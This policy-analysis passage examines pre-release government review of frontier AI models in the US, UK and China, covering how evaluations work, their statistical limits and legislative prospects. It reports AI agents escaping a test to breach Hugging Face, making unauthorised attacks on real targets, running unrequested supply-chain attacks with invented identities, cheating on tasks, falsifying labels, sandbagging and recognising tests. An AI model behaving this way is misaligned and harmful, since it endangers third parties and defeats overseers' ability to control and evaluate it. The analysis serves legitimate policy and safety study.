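The government may not have enough qualified people. CAISI has only about $10 million a year, and the NSA's experts know more about computer networks than about pathogens. The workload would depend on the definition of a covered model. If each review took 30 days and six companies each submitted five models or major updates a year, the NSA would have two or three reviews under way at a time, on average. If 20 companies each submitted an update every month, it would have about 20.

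Money would help with the smaller of these workloads. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, and Congress could fund the NSA's reviewers similarly. The 30-day deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it doesn't protect the public, because an overworked NSA would let models through unexamined. A 30-day review seems worth having only if it covers few models and the Energy Department's biologists and chemists help with it.

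A second complaint is that review would delay releases. Opponents fear America would lose ground to China, while Gottheimer says his bill is not about stopping AI or stifling innovation. Waiting also does harm at home, since hospitals and banks could use a better model to repair their software. But a company can show officials its model while still preparing the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and lose little time if the review goes well. The extension and repeated reviews of updates are more serious problems. Congress could reduce them by letting the NSA test only what has changed and allowing defenders to use a model during the review.

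Secrecy is a harder problem when the reviewer is an intelligence agency. The NSA will want to keep its test questions classified, and a company may receive recommendations that it can't discuss with customers or investors. A statute could still require the agency to publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how often it demanded changes. With those figures, Congress could at least notice if the NSA approved everything or regularly used its full 60 days.

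Officials might also use the review for political ends. A president who disliked a company could have his officials recommend costly changes to its model, or treat a competitor leniently because it had been generous to him. This fear has some basis. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), its advice to companies, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

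However, officials already had this opportunity in June, when they dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI without published criteria. A law that lists the relevant risks and sets a deadline would leave them less discretion, but only if companies could ask a court to enforce these limits. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so its independence from the president would have to come from outside checks.

Free-speech law could affect open-weight models in particular. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another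 appeals court treated source code as speech, but accepted that judges may consider what the code does as well as what it expresses.

The government has a better argument for reviewing weights than it had for reviewing encryption code. Programmers read source code to learn ideas from each other, but nobody can learn an idea by reading 400 billion numbers. The NSA would also be looking for dangerous skills, not opinions. The bill's deadline helps too, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly. It also required them to go to court to block a film, so a bill that made the NSA defend a refusal before a judge would be more likely to survive a challenge than one that left the developer to sue.

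Delays would also be harder on small companies than on large developers, which can sell their older models while they wait for approval. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has no other product would lose about $13 million during a 40-day delay. It would also have to hire people who know how to deal with the NSA. Several of the rival bills would exempt companies below a revenue limit. Such a limit is convenient but has little to do with danger, because a company with almost no income could train a model that is excellent at hacking. An exemption based on the model's abilities would be safer, and public money for the paperwork would help small firms that still need a review.

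Opponents of an NSA review can propose private auditors instead. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would need a licence, unlike the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord, so the government could exclude incompetent assessors.

According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer accepts that outside testers can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about the clearances, because a tester who cannot see classified information about foreign hackers has trouble judging how much a model would help those hackers. Like the Accord's auditors, the assessors would judge a company's safety system rather than what one model can do, so Congress could reasonably require both their assessments and the NSA's tests.

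### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, but none makes a developer wait for approval before release. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers whose models took more than 10^26 FLOP to train to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Illinois passed its law in July 2026, with disclosure duties starting in January 2027 and annual independent audits starting in 2028.

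### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in the 3 November elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. AI was one of the reasons. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The law firm finds support in both parties for mandatory safety rules, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

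Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. That would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has not said publicly whether he would veto this bill, but the executive order he signed in June explicitly avoided mandatory clearance.

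Democrats also have to agree on what they want. Some future committee chairs oppose a special panel on AI because they want to protect their committees' influence. The American AI Security Act already falls under two committees, Energy and Commerce as well as Intelligence. Senator Mark Warner may soon lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, but his proposal would have the standards agency NIST lead model testing. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

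Another dispute is how far federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that because of a similar clause it would do more harm than good as written. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would replace only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet agreed. Trahan may go ahead without him, but the bill could then lose Republican votes it would need in the Senate.

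A federal law on disclosure and audits therefore looks more likely in 2027 than a requirement that developers wait for NSA review before releasing a model. The most active legislators are working on a disclosure and audit law, which would apply nationwide what some states already require. Another serious incident could quickly change that. Gottheimer lists national security among the subjects on which the new Congress could act early, and he can present his proposed review as an addition to the other bills.

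The new majority can learn more about the existing review without passing a law. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on how companies test models before release, and questions about the staffing and independence of the Commerce Department's testing centre. Committees could also demand the secret framework that the White House finished in August.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants to pass his shutdown bill before then, but the American AI Security Act has been in committee for less than a month. If neither house acts on it in December, Gottheimer and Lawler will have to reintroduce it.

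## What can a test before release find, and what does it miss?

Requiring developers to wait for the NSA's tests would do little good if those tests missed dangerous skills. Much of the American testing is secret, so the best public record of how a government examines an unreleased model comes from Britain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Like CAISI, it can examine unreleased models only if their developers agree.

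### How an evaluation works

The developer gives the testers a version of the model, often with some safeguards switched off. This lets them measure what the model can do. They also test with safeguards on to measure how hard a customer would have to work to get the same help from the finished product. Both results matter for an online service, but the result without safeguards matters more for a model released with open weights.

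AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It then added capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. By the spring of 2026 it had 95 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each tests a single skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. A real intruder needs many such skills in sequence, so the institute moved from public puzzles to its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a realistic layout and several operating systems, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

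A model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, so the testers repeat each task, typically five or ten times. They also limit how many tokens the model may use in each attempt, and compare its results with those of earlier models on the same tasks. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

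Fixed tasks don't replace experts who study one product for a long time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff had early access, which helped them understand the system, and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections blocked the way. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI says its exchanges with the government testers helped it fix the flaws quickly. But customers already had the product when CAISI's staff found the flaws, so early access had not been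 enough to find them.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The network is small and weakly defended, nobody monitors it, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model completed the whole attack in three of them, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

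A month later the institute had a newer version of the same model, which completed the first range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Cooling Tower includes industrial control systems, but the April version had got stuck before reaching them, in the ordinary office part of the network. A government that had based a decision on the April test would soon have been relying on results for an outdated version.

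### How much ten attempts can settle

One success shows that a model can carry out such an attack, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, ten attempts would produce three or more successes only about once in 40 times, and three or fewer would be about equally rare if the rate were 65%.

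| Result | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |

The intervals for the April and May versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make it more likely that the improvement was real. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Digital Watch reports two complete attacks on The Last Ones in ten attempts, while AISI later reported three. With so few attempts, that difference means almost nothing.

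The first row of the table matters most for a decision to release. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, which might lead the reviewer to call it harmless. A criminal who ran the same model 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In the ranges, testers tell a model to attack. In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether a model would attack targets it had not been told to attack. AISI had run the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model.

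OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model received a difficult hacking challenge. Earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the model found online, so it could not reach any real system. The testers watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other programs depend on.

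With its cyber filters off, Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

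OpenAI's system card, published earlier, gives a lower figure of 60 runs in 499, or 12%. It is unclear why the two differ, though AISI may have changed the scenario or counted different actions. When the testers changed the instructions slightly to rule out internet access more explicitly, the system card's figure fell by a factor of 30, to 2 runs in 500. None of these figures estimates how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because AISI designed the situation to tempt it. The comparison between the three models is more useful.

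OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and its monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra seems to behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming but worse in a frustrating hacking challenge. A reviewer with time for only one of these tests could have judged Astra better or worse behaved than its predecessor, depending on which test they ran.

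AISI says the main limitation of its result is that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. This may have made it attack more readily, but that possibility isn't very reassuring, since models from other companies had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

### Why a low score can mislead

Testers can underestimate a model if they give it too few tokens or weak software. AISI limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time, and says this understates what recent models can do. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. A criminal with a bigger budget, or better software around the model, might get more out of it than the reviewer.

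Tests also become too easy. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months. By May, Mythos Preview could solve the six longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, so AISI could no longer use them to measure the model's ability.

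The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Nobody had planted a route into the network for the models to find.

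High scores also need careful interpretation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a faulty router setting gave the models direct access to internal systems they should have had to work their way into. The range had no security staff, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

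AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra but published the results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

Private testers can have even less time. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished GPT-6 Astra, and on only two of those days could it run large-scale tests and read the model's reasoning. In one experiment, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. But in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, it wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, because the model was so often aware of being tested and the time was so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence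 about the model in either direction.

Hiding a test from a capable model is hard. In April AISI reported that an agent inside a closed environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on some tests without being detected when researchers instructed it to. The company does not report that the model does this on its own. Still, a reviewer can no longer assume that a strong model with a poor score lacks the skill being tested.

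Models also cheat, which AISI defines as doing something forbidden or outside the task's limits to reach the goal. Every model it tested on cyber tasks tried this at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about one test in eight, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A score that includes cheating may overstate a model's skill at the intended task and hide a problem with its behaviour. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

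Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness, as the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 showed. After release, many more people try to get around the safeguards, with goals the testers may not have considered.

### Chinese models, tested after release

A developer cannot repair open weights that people have already downloaded, but it can build some safeguards into the weights before release, for instance by removing dangerous biology from the training data. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for models of proteins, but warned that the safeguard might not survive if someone else trained the model further.

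British and American officials have published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, but only after the models were released. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. In July CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it weaker at cyber tasks than the leading closed American models.

AISI also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models released four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Across the recent open models AISI tested, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

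These tests came too late to stop a release, but they help governments plan. If a closed American model shows a new hacking skill in February, officials should expect anyone to be able to download a model with a similar skill by the summer or early autumn. The comparison covers only narrow tasks, and the gap may be wider for long attacks such as The Last Ones. China's own pre-release tests concern content, so they add little information about hacking skills.

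### Harm before release

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test of an unreleased model and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked. Axios reports that the safeguards of American models hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the intrusion, so it used the Chinese open-weight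 model GLM-5.2 instead.

Later that month AISI had an accident of its own. Its staff ran hacking challenges 122 times, with cyber filters off for at least one model. They gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI found that in ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes.

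OpenAI notes that the staff had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI allowed no internet access for Zero Energy, which is safer but less realistic, because real attackers can look things up. Government testing can cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent, and every additional body that tests a dangerous model needs an environment as secure as the developer's.

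### Should officials review models during training?

The events of July are the best argument for starting review before a company has a product to release. OpenAI's safety policy already treats internal use of a model like Astra as dangerous. After the intrusion, the company encrypted Astra's saved copies, monitored every use of the model with tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules, including a large training run that resumed on 28 August. Some smaller runs were still paused when OpenAI published its account.

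OpenAI could therefore stop a large run and resume it later, which weakens the objection that interrupting training ruins it. But OpenAI both wrote these rules and decided when it had met them. An outside reviewer could check whether the rules had been met without the same interest in restarting quickly, and could also learn about near misses that a company might prefer not to publish.

Letting reviewers see the training code, data and weights creates considerable risks, because these are the company's most valuable secrets. Foreign spies could try to steal them from the reviewers as well as from the company, and the company would have to trust officials who also deal with its competitors. Reviewers could reduce these risks by working on the company's premises and taking away only their findings, but they would then depend on its staff for most of what they see.

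Finding qualified reviewers would cost more than running the tests. The median cost of a successful Zero Energy attempt with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. If the invented company saved a copy of its model every week during its 56-day run, testing each of the eight copies twelve times would cost about $16,000 at that price. But AISI needed five months to build the range, and experts still have to interpret the results.

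The Federation of American Scientists proposes borrowing such experts from research centres that the US government funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities, and restrictions on outside work mean they don't depend on developers for money. Under the proposal, they would check the standards for Executive Order 14409's cyber tests, because the NSA now both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation acknowledges that adding another assessor would take time and money. The centres' staff could also inspect training, but they would then have less time for finished models.

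The hardest problem is the lack of an agreed test for unfinished models. A copy from the middle of the large training run mostly continues text and follows instructions badly. It would probably fail a test on a cyber range, but officials would learn little from that about what it could do after further training. They could do some of that training themselves, but they would need the company's methods, which are among the secrets it most wants to protect. A rule that stopped a run whenever an early copy scored too high would therefore stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

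These objections are weaker against security inspections, which don't require predicting how capable the finished model will be. During the large training run, a language model predicts text and cannot attack a network, so the main danger is that someone steals the weights. The danger from the model itself starts when the company lets it use tools, whether in later training, in tests or in its staff's daily work. At that point an inspector can check whether the test environment is closed, who can copy the weights, and whether someone can shut the agents down at night.

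## How would the same model fare under Chinese and US review?

Suppose the invented company builds a successor to its 400-billion-parameter model. The new model has 2.5 trillion parameters and uses 1 trillion of them for each token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 47 days on 100,000 chips of the same kind as before. The company's own tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. The company plans to release the model as a public chatbot and publish its weights two months later.

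The company would not have to tell the Chinese or US government about the training run in advance. If it planned to offer the model in the EU, it would have to notify the European Commission beforehand, because the run is twenty times larger than the European threshold.

### A company in Shanghai

The Chinese company needs no known permit to train the model, and its staff can use it internally without telling the internet regulator, the CAC. Officials might still find out through a state shareholder or a state-run data centre. The training run is ten times larger than the largest Chinese run known as of October, so the company would probably mention it in its regular talks with officials. No published rule sets out what officials should then ask.

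Before launching the chatbot, the company must complete a filing. It tests the model against the 31 content risks and sends the results to the Shanghai internet office, where officials may also question the model themselves. The CAC can keep the chatbot offline by withholding the filing number, and it has no known deadline for deciding. The procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether the model can break into a network.

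A Chinese developer may already know whether its model can help with hacking or weapons, but the Chinese filing does not require those results. DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development, according to Mint. Mint also reports that Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi agents after researchers had used them to find out how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

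The weights fall under the Commerce Ministry's export rules. The model exceeds both numerical limits in the draft catalogue, so the cautious course is to register before publishing. Registration took DeepSeek and MiniMax at most six days, and officials apparently ran no tests. Under the final catalogue, the company would need a licence, which should be automatic unless officials classed the model as a prohibited system for generating malicious code.

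The company could also publish the weights before it files the chatbot. The CAC might then hold back the chatbot for months over its answers about a political leader, while people abroad could download the same model and use it to attack hospitals.

### A company in San Francisco

An American company with a model of this size has disclosure duties under California's law but no duties to the federal government during training. If it has signed the White House Accord, it also needs an auditor, who might not test how well the model can hack.

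Before launch, the company can ask whether the model is covered by the review under Executive Order 14409. A model with these skills probably is, though only officials know the threshold. The government then gets up to 30 days with the model before selected partners receive it. If the company has an agreement with CAISI, the agency can also test for other dangers, such as help with chemical weapons.

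If officials found the results alarming and asked for two more weeks, the company could refuse, but after the June order against Anthropic it would probably wait.

The voluntary review has no separate stage for publishing the weights, and an export order could not recall them once they were published. Officials worried about the model would therefore have a reason to step in early, perhaps before they had finished testing it.

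### The same company under the American AI Security Act

If Congress passes the bill, the company will have to give the NSA access to the model before it launches the chatbot. The Commerce Department has yet to define a covered model, but this one would qualify under almost any definition based on computation or hacking ability. The NSA will have up to 60 days for its review and can hold the launch until the company carries out its recommendations. It cannot delay the launch by missing its own deadline.

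When the company publishes the weights two months later, it may not need another US review. MeriTalk describes two triggers for review, a first release and a substantial modification, and publishing the unmodified weights of a model that customers already use may be neither. The company must submit its deployment plans, so the NSA could consider publication during its first review. But if the company decided after that review to publish the weights, the NSA might have approved a chatbot with filters that do not come with the weights. Congress could close this gap by treating publication of the weights as a separate release.

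| | Chinese filing | Chinese export registration | US practice | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | binding | binding | voluntary, with export orders possible | binding if passed |
| Trigger | chatbot for the mainland public | export of a listed technology | developer's choice and a secret cyber threshold | first release or substantial modification |
| Object of review | answers and training data | the transaction | cyber skills; other dangers by agreement | cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers |
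| Tester | company, then possibly officials | none known | federal agencies, including CAISI | NSA |
| Deadline | none known | none known; two cases took at most six days | 30 days of access, but no limit on deciding whether a model is covered | 30 days, plus 30 once |
| Publicity | list of successful filings | no public register known | framework secret; CAISI reports halted | no duty to publish reported |
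| Appeal | usually no formal refusal to challenge | none reported | only against a binding order | none reported |
| Open weights | not clearly covered | registration now, automatic licence later | no separate stage | reviewed if they are the first release |
| Training run | training data only | not reviewed | voluntary advice | documents, after the run |

The American bill is the only one of the four that would require a government body to test this model's hacking skills before release. Chinese officials have the firmest control over the chatbot because they can take as long as they like, but they would use that control to examine other things.

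### The argument about competition

Opponents of mandatory review say it would slow American companies while Chinese ones got ahead. President Trump makes the broadest version of this argument. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen in November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

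Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is more careful, told CNBC in May that he wants both the most innovation and the highest level of safety, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. He later warned a House committee that large laboratories could capture the regulators and stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Capture is a serious objection to some kinds of review, but it would also apply in a country with no foreign rivals.

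Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made a similar remark in support of federal rules. FedScoop reports that she was talking about fifty different state laws when she said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", and that she was co-sponsoring a federal bill to replace some of them.

The opposing argument is that China already reviews its models, so American companies would lose less by accepting review too. Hogue-Spears provides most of the material for this argument, though he writes for compliance staff and doesn't endorse the American AI Security Act. He writes that China has published its requirements, while Washington "preserves its legal deniability". Mint likewise notes that the state imposes many Chinese safeguards, whereas American ones depend more on companies' promises.

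Gottheimer's case for his bill does not depend on China having its own review. He told New Jersey 101.5 that he wants to "win the race the right way". He and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, have also introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The act would protect American developers from some Chinese competition, but only for federal customers.

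The two sides have different reviews in mind. Opponents picture officials withholding the most capable American models from every customer, which the bill would let the NSA do. The Chinese filing covers content and applies only to services for the mainland public. If the only question is how many days a company loses, it matters a great deal which market the review delays, but not whether officials are asking about politics or hacking.

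The Shanghai company can sell access to a bank in Brazil while the CAC is still testing its chatbot, whereas the San Francisco company would have to wait for the NSA before its first sale anywhere. The Chinese filing therefore does little in world markets to offset the delay that the American bill would cause. The filing matters most inside China, where the leading American chatbots are largely absent anyway.

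### How long have reviews delayed releases?

The best evidence of long delays in China is still the months companies waited in 2023 while the CAC wrote its rules. Hogue-Spears counts 16 days for Ernie Bot, which excludes that wait but may fairly reflect how long review takes once a company knows what officials want.

Nobody has published waiting times for 2026 filings. The CAC completed 133 in September and October, but each could have taken three weeks or nine months. Companies that gave up don't appear in the figures.

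The American evidence is more precise but covers few models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners for 13 days, and Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. For models released since then, outsiders can't tell how much of any delay came from the government and how much from the companies' own caution.

These periods are short compared with the American lead. On the UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tasks, open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. A 30-day review is a seventh to a quarter of that gap, and a 60-day review is about a quarter to a half.

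The loss would stay the same from one model to the next, provided the company starts training each one on schedule. Suppose it finishes a model every 1 January and 1 July, and a Chinese rival matches each one five months later. With a 30-day review, customers get the American models on 31 January and 31 July, so the lead they see shrinks from five months to four and stays there. It would shrink further only if the reviews took longer each time, or if the company lost so much income or staff time that its next model was late.

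The lead might shrink by even less. Bessent accuses Chinese developers of stealing from American models by distilling them. If he is right and they rely mainly on released models, delaying an American model's release also delays their chance to distill it.

A review could do more damage in two ways. If each update needed a 30-day review, a company that updates its model every month would always be selling last month's version. And if the NSA fell behind, companies might submit models before they had finished training them, and officials would learn less from the tests.

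Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to keep building more capable models even if it adds a capability review, and to limit who can use them. If he is right, neither country's release review would decide who leads in research. Access to chips probably matters more. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese company that can no longer rent the machines for a large training run is set back by much more than a month.

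On this evidence, a 30-day review of a few models a year would burden American developers somewhat, but it would not by itself put China ahead. The competition argument is much stronger against a review that covers every update or lets officials pause the review deadline.

### Beijing's objections

Chinese officials and state media have criticised American proposals to slow AI, mainly one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei rather than the NSA bill. In September, Amodei called for companies and governments to pace frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported him. China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports, and compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The foreign ministry's spokesman,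 Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation served nobody.

This complaint has considerable merit. The companies calling for a slower pace are ahead, and a common limit on pace would help whoever is in the lead. Officials in Washington have also spoken of rules that other countries would simply adopt. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and then "roll those out to the world". The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had federal agencies work on international standards with like-minded governments and, according to FedScoop, expressly excluded China. Both give Chinese officials reason to expect that American safety rules will come with a trade barrier.

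The charge of exclusion is less accurate for Amodei's plan, parts of which would need governments around the world, including authoritarian ones, to cooperate, according to an Associated Press report that New Jersey 101.5 carried. The charge also describes the American AI Security Act poorly, because an NSA review of American models places no duty on Chinese developers. China might benefit from such a review. Its state security minister warned in September that American models could endanger Chinese infrastructure, and if a review led a developer to remove a dangerous capability from a model, Chinese networks would be safer too.

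Beijing also disagrees about method. Its officials prefer obligations on developers, state-backed standards and outside tests to a general slowdown, and they have not joined Amodei in proposing independent monitors inside companies. CNA reports that since early 2026 China has pushed to bring AI into every industry. A government with that aim will see slower frontier development as an economic loss, and will want more than an American company's warning before accepting it.

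### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two countries' first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions review before release.

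On 10 November, Bessent said he expected China and the United States to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. As far as is publicly known, the two governments have come no closer than this to discussing each other's reviews.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and for human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable AI rules for safety, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate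 AI rules*. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before their September summit he had said both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of 4 December, neither government appears to have published any results. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

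### What the incident channel could reveal

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri writes that an incident channel can warn a government about a model that has already caused trouble. Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

The channel is still mostly a plan. Public statements do not reveal who will staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo expects an alert if, for example, an autonomous agent breaks into websites in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says both governments first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. He says they must then agree on when to tell each other, and will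 probably need technical staff.

The United States has no such general federal rule. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of designated models to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reports could still be slow. OpenAI traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after it ended, and Moran's bill would have allowed it another week to report. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government might have learned their origin from the US government two weeks after the attack.

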